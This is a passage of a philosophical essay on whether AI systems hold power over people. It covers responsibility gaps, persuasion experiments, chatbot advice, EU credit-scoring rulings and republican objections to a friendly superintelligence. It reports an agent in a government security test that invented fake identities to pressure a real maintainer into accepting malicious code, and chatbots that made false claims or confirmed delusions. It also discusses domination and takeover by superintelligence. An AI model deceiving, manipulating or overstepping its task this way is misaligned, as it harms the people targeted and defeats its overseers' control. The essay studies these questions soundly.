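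Courtenage reaches a similar conclusion. He holds that responsible agents control what they do, intend to do it, and know what harm will follow. Coercion and covert manipulation excuse people because they undermine control, and he regards a machine's design as a form of covert manipulation. He does not extend this argument to corporations, because their human members bring their own free choices to the group's decisions. He allows that future designers might specify a machine so abstractly that it would be free enough to be responsible.

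An obvious objection is that nobody chooses their genes or early upbringing. Mele's theory can answer this because most people can later revise what their parents taught them, whereas a manipulator bypasses that ability. A robot that could revise its values over many years would be harder to exclude, as Courtenage seems to concede by making an exception.

The outcome of this dispute matters for responsibility but has little bearing on power. Suppose a rival government secretly brainwashes a general and then collapses. The general keeps giving orders out of implanted hatred, and his troops obey. He may not deserve blame for the villages they burn, but the villagers are plainly in his power. Johnson's point that a computer's purposes come from its designers is compatible with saying that a computer, too, can hold power without deserving blame once its designers can no longer direct it.

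### Deciding how to treat machines

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argue that philosophers should stop debating the conditions for moral agency and ask instead how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. A cleaning company that loses a contract might want an explanation, an apology, compensation or a promise of fairer treatment next time. A firm could program its purchasing software to explain the decision, and perhaps to pay small sums in compensation, but decide that a manager should make any apology.

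Dividing the problem this way is sensible, and lets people make rules before philosophers agree on what a mind is. But it can't avoid the old debate entirely. The value of an apology from software seems to depend on whether the software can recognise that it did something wrong, which is one of the conditions Behdadi and Munthe hoped to set aside.

### Rawls's two moral powers

Another way to argue that machines could have moral standing starts from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism*, he holds that someone must have two "moral powers" to be a full and equal member of society in questions of justice, and that having both is enough. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view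 of what is worthwhile in life. "Powers" here means capacities, not power over other people, so even a prisoner in solitary confinement has both.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad. Part of their argument is that Rawls wanted a conception of the person that citizens could share despite deep disagreements about the mind or the soul, and requiring sentience would bring those disagreements back. A machine without feelings could therefore in principle be a person, able to make valid claims on others in its own right. They respond to the objection that suffering is what matters by arguing that it would be grossly inadequate to treat human beings merely as things that can suffer, and that the same would be true of artificial persons.

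Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think any current system qualifies, or that future ones will acquire the two moral powers by accident. Developers would probably have to build these powers in on purpose, and the powers would have to last. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient in that time, but it could hardly hold a conception of the good over a lifetime. They tentatively favour accepting artificial persons while rethinking what such persons and human beings would owe one another. They reject simply giving artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans, because the two kinds of person would exist so differently. One could also take the argument as a reason to abandon Rawls's conception, an option Lazar briefly defended in earlier work.

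The conclusion depends on accepting Rawls's conception, and Véliz's followers would deny that a machine without feelings can have the second moral power, the capacity for a conception of the good. If nothing without feelings can value anything, such a machine can pursue a goal but can't have a conception of the good.

A machine that was a person in Rawls's sense would be much closer to being responsible, since it could understand fair terms and choose to break them. Holding power would not require that capacity, however, because none of Lazar's three conditions for it mentions justice.

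### Responsibility gaps

If machines can't be responsible, there may be no one responsible for some of the harm they do. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that the maker or operator of a machine is ordinarily responsible for what it does because he can predict and control it. Machines that learn while in use change the rules they follow, so at some point their makers can no longer predict or control them. It would then be unfair to blame the makers, but blaming the machines makes no sense either. Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to deal with the gap.

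Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Its programmers warned the army that it might choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it out could not foresee or prevent this choice. Sparrow argues that nobody could punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. He compares it with a child soldier, who may act too independently for his commander to control and still be too young to take the blame. Since Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths like these, he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

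In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that any such gap exists. He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of cases. Lukes's distinctions in his dialogue with Hayward help show what this could mean. People can be legally responsible, because of their office, for a bankruptcy they did nothing to cause, and voters can call a politician to account for an injustice that began before she was born. A bank could similarly name an executive to answer for everything its model does. The self-employed applicant would then have someone to complain to and perhaps sue.

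This closes part of the gap by giving victims someone who must respond, but it doesn't show that the executive deserves blame for a pattern nobody could have found. People can also accept responsibility by office and then do little about it. After Katrina, President Bush declared himself "responsible for the problem, and for the solution", but Lukes complains that he never accounted for his officials' failures, while the reconstruction he promised amounted to little.

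### Power with and without moral agency

The following table separates power from moral agency. Power always concerns particular people, so each entry has to be read with someone in mind.

| | Moral agent | Not a moral agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has power | A bank manager who sets the threshold for rejecting applicants | A five-year-old king whose ministers carry out his whims; possibly the AI purchasing agent |
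| Lacks power | An applicant waiting for the manager's decision | The thermostat that a landlord locked at 14 degrees |

The child king is the most important example here because we can judge his case without a theory of machines. Suppose his ministers believe that God appointed him and would never dare refuse an order. He dislikes a courtier's hat and has her banished. He could have let her stay, and nobody overrules him. He is too young to be a moral agent by the standard conception, yet the courtier has lost her home because of his choice.

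A follower of Lukes might answer that the real power lies with the ministers, who are adults and could disobey. The ministers do have power, and they deserve blame. But every ruler depends on other people to carry out orders, and if that meant rulers had no power, hardly any ruler would ever have had it. The king's case shows that a power holder need not be a moral agent, though it can't show that machines hold power, because he is human.

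### Testing the argument

With these distinctions in hand, the short argument can be stated more carefully:

1. Power matters morally only if its holder can be morally responsible for using it.
2. Only moral agents can be morally responsible.
3. No AI system is a moral agent.
4. Therefore no AI system holds power that matters morally.

Premise 3 is well supported for existing systems. Semler defends it, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's systems lack the two moral powers. Floridi and Sanders disagree, mainly because they use a less demanding definition of "moral agent". But premise 3 could become false, and on Semler's account that would not require a conscious machine.

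Premise 2 is nearly true by definition if responsibility means deserving blame. When Floridi and Sanders call a program accountable, they mean that people may switch it off. Stephen Darwall describes a much stronger kind of accountability between persons, in which one person has the standing to demand something of another.

Premise 1 is the weak point, and it is ambiguous. If "power that matters morally" means power whose holder can deserve blame, premise 1 is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that an AI system cannot deserve blame. Those who think AI systems can hold power, including Lazar, can accept that.

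If the phrase means power that matters morally to the people subject to it, premise 1 is false. The banished courtier has a serious complaint about living under a ruler who can ruin her on a whim, whether or not he is old enough to blame. The villagers can object to the brainwashed general's power on the same grounds. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, judges relations of power by how far they enable the people they affect to help shape them. We can apply this moral standard without first finding someone to blame. Abizadeh defines power without implying that holding it is wrong, and points out that people may welcome another's power over them.

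A defender of premise 1 could respond that a flood also matters morally to its victims, and that the purchasing agent may likewise be only a cause of harm, or what Brey calls a moral factor. But the cleaning companies study the software's preferences, hire night staff to satisfy them, and worry about displeasing it in ways that people don't usually worry about displeasing a river. These are common signs of living under someone's power. These signs aren't proof, because people have also made sacrifices to rivers. The software must still meet the conditions for agency, but those conditions don't require it to know right from wrong.

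Premise 1 can't be defended by definition either. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This definition excludes the power of water to dissolve sugar, and Gilabert would not attribute power to a system of property rights, but he does not also require responsibility. He warns against settling substantive disputes about power "by definitional fiat". Someone who makes moral agency part of the meaning of power does this, and would still need another word for what the cleaning companies are facing.

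Premise 1 may even get the moral importance of such power backwards. A company that loses a contract to a rival can tell a human clerk that it has kept its prices down for years, or that twenty families depend on the work. The clerk may ignore this, but she can see why it counts. Semler argues that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it replaces what should be a moral action with mere behaviour. If so, the software's lack of moral agency gives suppliers another reason to complain about its power, and they should complain to the manager who gave it the budget.

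## How far AI systems change what people decide

How seriously to take the suppliers' complaint depends partly on how much AI systems change what people do. The 0.55 for the loan officer was invented. To get a real figure, a researcher has to find out what similar people do without the system. Many studies of AI users don't make this comparison, but experiments on persuasion do.

### Persuading strangers in a chat window

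Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than human communicators, and they lost to professional debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had changed. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

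In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world champion debaters, and most of them could win up to £1,000.

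| Persuaders | Number | Experience or preparation | Average shift compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each (median) | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
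| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 6 models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater, canvasser or member of the public reliably did better than the AI average.

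These shifts are not yet values of Dahl's M, which is a difference between two probabilities. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points or that one person in five moved by 65. A more useful figure concerns the people who opposed a proposal at the start. Of those who talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. If x is ending up in support, then

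M = 0.48 − P(support after the neutral chat)

Hackenburg and colleagues compare the 48% with the human persuaders' results, not with the neutral chat. But the average shifts suggest that even the least successful human group converted more opponents than the neutral chat did. If so, M is between 0.24 and 0.48. That is a large effect for 15 minutes of typing, although stating an opinion in a survey does not commit the respondent to anything.

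The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a chat with Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a neutral AI, 2,888 people could donate any of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The size of this effect in Dahl's terms depends on the choice of x. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser, so replacing the canvasser with the AI adds about 0.06 to the probability of a donation. Most of the AI's advantage came from donors giving more. If x were defined as giving at least half the bonus, the difference in the same data might be bigger.

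Most of the change in opinions did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The fading makes little difference to a tenant who has already signed a settlement at the end of her chat, but it matters a lot to a campaign that talks to voters in spring for an autumn election. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

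### Volume, speed and false claims

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37.

Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

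In Brey's terms, this falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation. The participants changed their minds because they heard reasons, but they could not check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and some may have thought they were talking to a person. Telling people they are talking to an AI might not help much, since other researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

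In these experiments, the researchers chose the proposal, the side to argue and the general strategy. The models chose which facts to use, including some that were false, so they had a little of the discretion that a junior clerk has. But the researchers could have told them to argue the opposite side, and in one experimental condition they did shorten the models' replies. The experiments support the first condition of Lazar's test, that a system can make a substantial difference to someone, but not the third, because the researchers were in effective control throughout.

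Hackenburg and colleagues draw a similar lesson for politics, where influence may go to the campaigns and companies that can afford the best systems, or to the developers who decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones. In all three cases the AI is a very effective instrument.

The size of the effect outside an experiment is uncertain. The participants were paid, so the results leave out people who would have closed the window after one message. They also talked to strangers. A doctor texting her own patient, or a friend texting a friend, may be harder for an AI to beat.

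### Advice that people ask for

People often ask a chatbot what to do about their own problems, which is closer to the tenant's situation than a debate about British policy is. Deferring to advice can be reasonable, as when a patient follows a doctor's recommendation, and it can stop short of obedience. Hackenburg and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) as evidence that AI can change people's moral stance.

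Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs that people were handing over their judgement to Claude in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, with two outside colleagues.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Deferring to an AI is not enough by itself to count as disempowerment. Since they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another graded this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". Its grades were within one level of a human rater's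 more than 95% of the time.

The most common kind of severe case, in which the model confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which accounts for about 40% of use.

The transcripts show how people hand over a decision. Some users asked "am I wrong" about a quarrel with a partner, and the model called the partner "toxic" or told the user to leave. Others asked what to write to someone they were dating. The model wrote the message for them, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before sending it, and they came back for the next one. Users rarely pushed back, though they did so more often against advice on what to do than against judgments about who was right.

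A few conversations contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 5,600, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a message the model drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgement that was not their own, but they could have found one only if the user had recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

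Small percentages can still mean many people. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, about 18,000 of those conversations would show signs that someone had acted against their own values.

None of these figures can be converted into Dahl's M, because there was no comparison group. Suppose a chatbot writes break-up messages for a hundred men, and ninety send them. If eighty would have ended the relationship that week anyway, the chatbot's M for the break-up is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Its M for the wording is close to 0.90, since hardly any of the men would have written the same message. The study doesn't provide either value of M, and it can't separate the chatbot's effect from the kind of person who asks it for instructions. The men's regret would be some evidence that they would have written something else, though people also regret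 messages they wrote themselves.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of approving ratings than average. Ratings fell below average where users had acted on the advice and regretted it. But they stayed above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, and most of those users never expressed regret. Asking people whether they are satisfied will therefore not uncover Lukes's third dimension of power.

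In the rated sample, worrying conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Newer models may have contributed, but the mix of users who leave ratings may also have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The instrument view fits these conversations less well than it fits the persuasion experiments, because nobody at Anthropic decides whether a particular user should leave her boyfriend. The company does influence how the model tends to answer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible replies and is used to train a chatbot. On 360 invented prompts designed to get the chatbot to take over from the user, the preference model neither strongly rewarded nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies. Developers can measure such a tendency and try to train against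 it, which gives them some control over the advice future users will get but does not help a user who is about to act on the advice she already has.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

When the loan officer follows bad advice, most of the harm falls on the applicant, whereas chatbot users who follow bad advice bear most of the harm themselves. Persuasion experiments and chat transcripts can't show how often officials like her go along with a score. To find out, researchers would have to give similar officers the same files, some copies with the score and some without.

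European judges have had to deal with such scores without that evidence. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

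That answer mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA could argue that the article did not apply to it.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it had no doubt that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. It then had to decide whether the score significantly affected the applicant. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was too low. The Court concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. This conclusion depends on the German court's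 finding about how banks behave, as a commentary on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. An applicant could ask both and still not learn why she was turned down.

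The finding about banks gives only one of the two probabilities in Dahl's formula. It puts the probability of refusal given a low score close to 1, but does not show how often the bank would have refused the same people without the score. Suppose, hypothetically, that a bank refuses 95% of low scorers and would have refused 70% of them anyway. Then M = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, yet the score would still count as a decision. That rule is sensible for a court, since an applicant can hardly prove what a bank would have done without a score. But it means the judgment is not evidence that credit scores have a large effect on lending.

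It also makes the legal status of a score depend on how people use it. Suppose the loan officer's scores came from an outside agency whose software stayed the same throughout. Her original 85% rejection rate might well count as drawing strongly on the score, but the 50% rate after the bank relaxed its rule on overrides is much harder to describe that way.

The Court treated the score as the agency's decision and did not say that software holds power. The legal duties fall on the agency. Such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must at least give the person the right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the result.

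The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, describes how a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. According to the Court, whoever is responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

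An explanation of this kind resembles Dahl's measure, since both compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. But Dahl compares what happens with and without A's act, whereas the explanation keeps the scoring system in place and changes details about the applicant. It can help her find and challenge an error, and it can also lead her to plan her life around the score. If she learns that two more years in the same job would have got her the contract, she may stay in a job she wanted to leave, much as the hairdresser did not rent a chair in a salon.

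The EU may soon amend the GDPR. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on changes to data protection rules. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. On 10 November, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the changes as proposals, so the Court's interpretation of the law in the two judgments still applied.

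### Pressure that failed

The persuaders, chatbots and scoring systems described so far affected people while arguing, advising or scoring, as someone had asked them to. An AI agent may also pressure people as a means to some other end, without anyone telling it to.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, set agents a cybersecurity challenge as part of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The code of such projects is public, and outsiders can propose changes, but a maintainer has to approve them. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

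The agent's behaviour was only partly "unprompted". Nobody told it to deceive or pressure anyone, but it was trying to complete its assigned task. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although AISI saw similar behaviour in runs with adequate instructions. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs across seven models. It doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real. The tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how common it is in everyday use.

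The agent tried to exercise power over the maintainer and failed. The orders Dahl gave on his street corner also changed nothing. But a single refusal does not prove that M was zero. If the fake identities had raised the chance of approval from 1% to 20%, M would have been 0.19, even though the maintainer would still have refused four times out of five. Estimating M would require many similar requests, some with the pressure and some without.

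The incident is almost the reverse of the persuasion experiments, in which AI systems had large effects but people chose what they should argue for. Here, the agent found its own way of pursuing the task but had no substantial effect on the maintainer. The unsanctioned behaviour ran from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert. They had been able to stop the agent all along, but effective control also requires knowing that there is something to stop, and until the alert they did not know.

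The maintainer was also in a better position than the loan officer, who can lose part of her bonus for overriding a score. The maintainer could approve or reject the code, and AISI mentions no penalty for rejecting it. The agent relied on manipulation, and the maintainer caught the malicious code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. A maintainer with hundreds of requests to review each week, like the manager who can read only 25 of the purchasing agent's 500 contracts, might well have approved the code.

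## Whether power over people is wrong when the system is benevolent

The maintainer was right to refuse the agent's code, because it was malicious. But suppose a system aims only at what is good for people, is usually right about what that is, and is so capable that nobody can refuse it. Many people would find little to complain about, but republican political theorists would object because they think even the slave of a kind master is unfree.

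### What makes power dominating

The leading modern version of this idea is Philip Pettit's. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces it to ancient Rome, where people contrasted the slave, who depended on a master's will, with the free person, who could choose as he wished regardless of what others wanted. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) quotes the definition from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997): A dominates B to the extent that A has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that B is in a position to make.

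On Pettit's account, interfering means removing one of B's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking out at election time has the capacity to interfere even if he lets her say what she likes, because she speaks only with his permission. The choices also have to matter, and Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens a person's "basic liberties", such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs.

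In 1997, Pettit called interference arbitrary if whoever interferes can do so at will, without being forced to consider the interests and opinions of the people affected. But the word can mislead, since a ruler who has excellent reasons for every decision doesn't seem arbitrary. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, points out that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Interference is uncontrolled when the person affected does not control it, however good the reasons for it. Pettit now says that he only ever meant "arbitrary" to describe unchecked power, and that readers who took it as a moral judgement misunderstood his definition.

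Simpson illustrates the idea of control with a drinks cabinet. Suppose you give a friend the key and make her promise to return it no sooner than 24 hours after you ask for it. When she refuses to hand it over on Friday night, she interferes with your choice, but on terms you set. If she had instead kept the key on her own initiative because she thought you drank too much, she would have dominated you, even if she was right about your drinking.

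No single citizen can control a state like this. Pettit's solution is for citizens to control it together, by voting and contesting its decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. They will still lose some disputes. The state passes Pettit's "tough-luck test" if someone who hates a decision, such as one to build a prison behind her house, has good reason to think that it was just bad luck and did not depend on officials' hostility towards her.

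For relations between citizens, he proposes the "eyeball test", which requires that people be able to look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have such reasons, not on how they feel, because a timid person may cower before an equal, a brave person may defy a master, and someone can be dominated without knowing it.

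### Sparrow's argument against a friendly superintelligence

Sparrow applies this theory to superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, said that such machines might keep us as pets if we were lucky. Many researchers who worry about superintelligent machines hope to avoid the danger by making them friendly. Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming, but argues that if it is, friendliness would not be enough.

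Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs his argument step by step. In shortened form it runs:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. Therefore we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

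Few people would reject premise 1 outright. Premises 2 and 3 follow from Pettit's theory, so Sparrow has to defend premise 4 against the objection that a friendly machine would interfere only when this was in our interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

One proposal for avoiding this result is that the machine should consult us by asking what we want and listening to our deliberations, and then find the most efficient way to achieve our goals. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can clearly be a tool for reaching our own goals. But he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and they must be able to check it if it fails to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing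 it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, in which case it would consult us only for as long as it chose to.

Another proposal is to build the machine so that it never wants to harm us. Sparrow distinguishes a machine that never will want to harm us from one that can't want to. If the first machine wanted to harm us, it could, so we would still be subject to its will. The second might leave us free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also finds it unclear whether something with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent. Fixing the machine's motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of our interests might come to differ from ours.

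Sparrow adds that people could not pass the eyeball test with such a machine. They would have a strong incentive to please it, as dogs and cats please the people who feed them, and worrying about how it might respond would make it harder for them to plan.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck objects that the same argument would make God's existence unwelcome. Adapting a minimal definition from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, he takes God to be a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine. Each of Sparrow's replies then applies to God. God's goodness would not stop God from being a dictator. God might consult us, but we could never overthrow God, and we could hardly look God in the eye as equals. So people who hope that God exists must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

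A convinced republican can accept that people living under an all-powerful God would be unfree in Pettit's sense, which isn't an absurd view. The comparison also overlooks that people have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, but not whether to create God. And God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make a machine friendly and find out whether they had succeeded. The comparison does show that many people want some things more than republican freedom.

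Luck's own solution is to weaken premise 1, which he defends by describing two futures. In both, a superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that gradually corrupt people, until they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its machine dominates us. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while something exists that would interfere with us only when it was right to do so.

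Luck supports this with an argument from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who holds that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing this power entirely would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more than freedom from it. He concludes only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children.

The story of the two futures is partly persuasive. A republican would also want to stop humanity from dominating aliens, but would normally want people to control whatever stopped them. In Luck's case everyone is corrupt, so a check under human control would fail, and the loss of freedom is worth accepting. This does not establish his stronger conclusion that, with the right kind of dominator, our loss of freedom would not make a friendly superintelligence bad. The people in the second future have lost something important, even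 if the aliens' lives matter more.

The story also assumes that the machine is good. People deciding whether to build such a machine would have to judge whether it was good before it had power over them, and they could not take the power back if they were wrong. Luck himself is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator.

The two philosophers are closer than their conclusions suggest. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. If so, premise 2 is true only other things being equal, and the argument shows that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious downside, which Sparrow thinks writers on its benefits seldom acknowledge. That conclusion is important, but it does not by itself show that people should stop the research, which also depends on how large the benefits would be and whether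 safer systems could provide them.

### Three kinds of disempowerment

It is easier to see what a benevolent machine would cost with the help of Bales's distinctions. Bales describes three ways in which AI might disempower people:

- Domination is being subject to illegitimate power.
- Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life, for instance by getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
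- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

A friendly superintelligence could disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. It might cure diseases and end poverty, which would leave most people more able to live well than they are now, but still deny them a say. In one of Bales's examples, humans keep a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say.

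Bales also distinguishes potential domination, in which a system could exercise illegitimate power over people, from active domination, in which it does. He thinks potential domination would plausibly follow if AI systems became very capable and numerous and controlled vital military and economic systems, although some AI systems might set up institutions that protected people from the others.

Active domination is less certain. A system would have to be strong enough to overpower humans, yet weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that it must exist. Force would probably also have to benefit the system more than trading with humans. He regards the existing arguments for radical disempowerment as speculative.

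This uncertainty about active domination doesn't affect Sparrow's objection, because he objects to potential domination. Evidence that AI systems would prefer trade to force would reassure people who expect a violent takeover, but trading partners can still have the power to dominate each other. Bales, unlike Pettit, defines domination by whether power is legitimate. On his definition, a benevolent ruler dominates people only if it has no right to rule them.

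### Machines too constrained to be agents

If only agents can dominate, as most republicans think, then replacing government officials with algorithms might leave people freer. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, reports an argument of this kind by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram. They argue that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and aren't affected by hunger or wounded pride. Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm may just transmit the will of its creators. They say that if a bank uses one to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials.

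This raises a dilemma for Sparrow. Suppose two cities put computer systems in charge of housing, and nobody can now stop them. In the first city, the system is an agent that could turn against the residents but never will. In the second, engineers have constrained the system so tightly that it is no longer an agent. Each system moves an old man from his home of forty years to a smaller flat near a hospital because this will probably lengthen his life, and neither system will reconsider. If only agents can dominate people, the first man is dominated and the second is not, but the second man would hardly consider himself better off.

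More systems count as agents than Sparrow suggests. Luck points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. For Pettit, an agent is a system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. A housing system with permanently fixed goals could easily meet this standard.

A constrained agent might lack the power to interfere at will. According to Simpson, Pettit holds that a moral conviction against interfering does not prevent domination, because people can act against their convictions. An internal check does prevent domination if it makes the agent unable to interfere, as a phobia would. A machine that was unable to want to harm people would be like someone with a phobia, so its power to harm them would not amount to domination.

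But the old man objects to being moved for his own good, on the system's assessment of his interests rather than his own, and not to the risk of harm. Luck notes that Pettit calls this kind of paternalism "an exemplar of domination". To solve this problem, engineers would need to make the system unable to move people who had no control over the decision, because removing all malice from it would not be enough.

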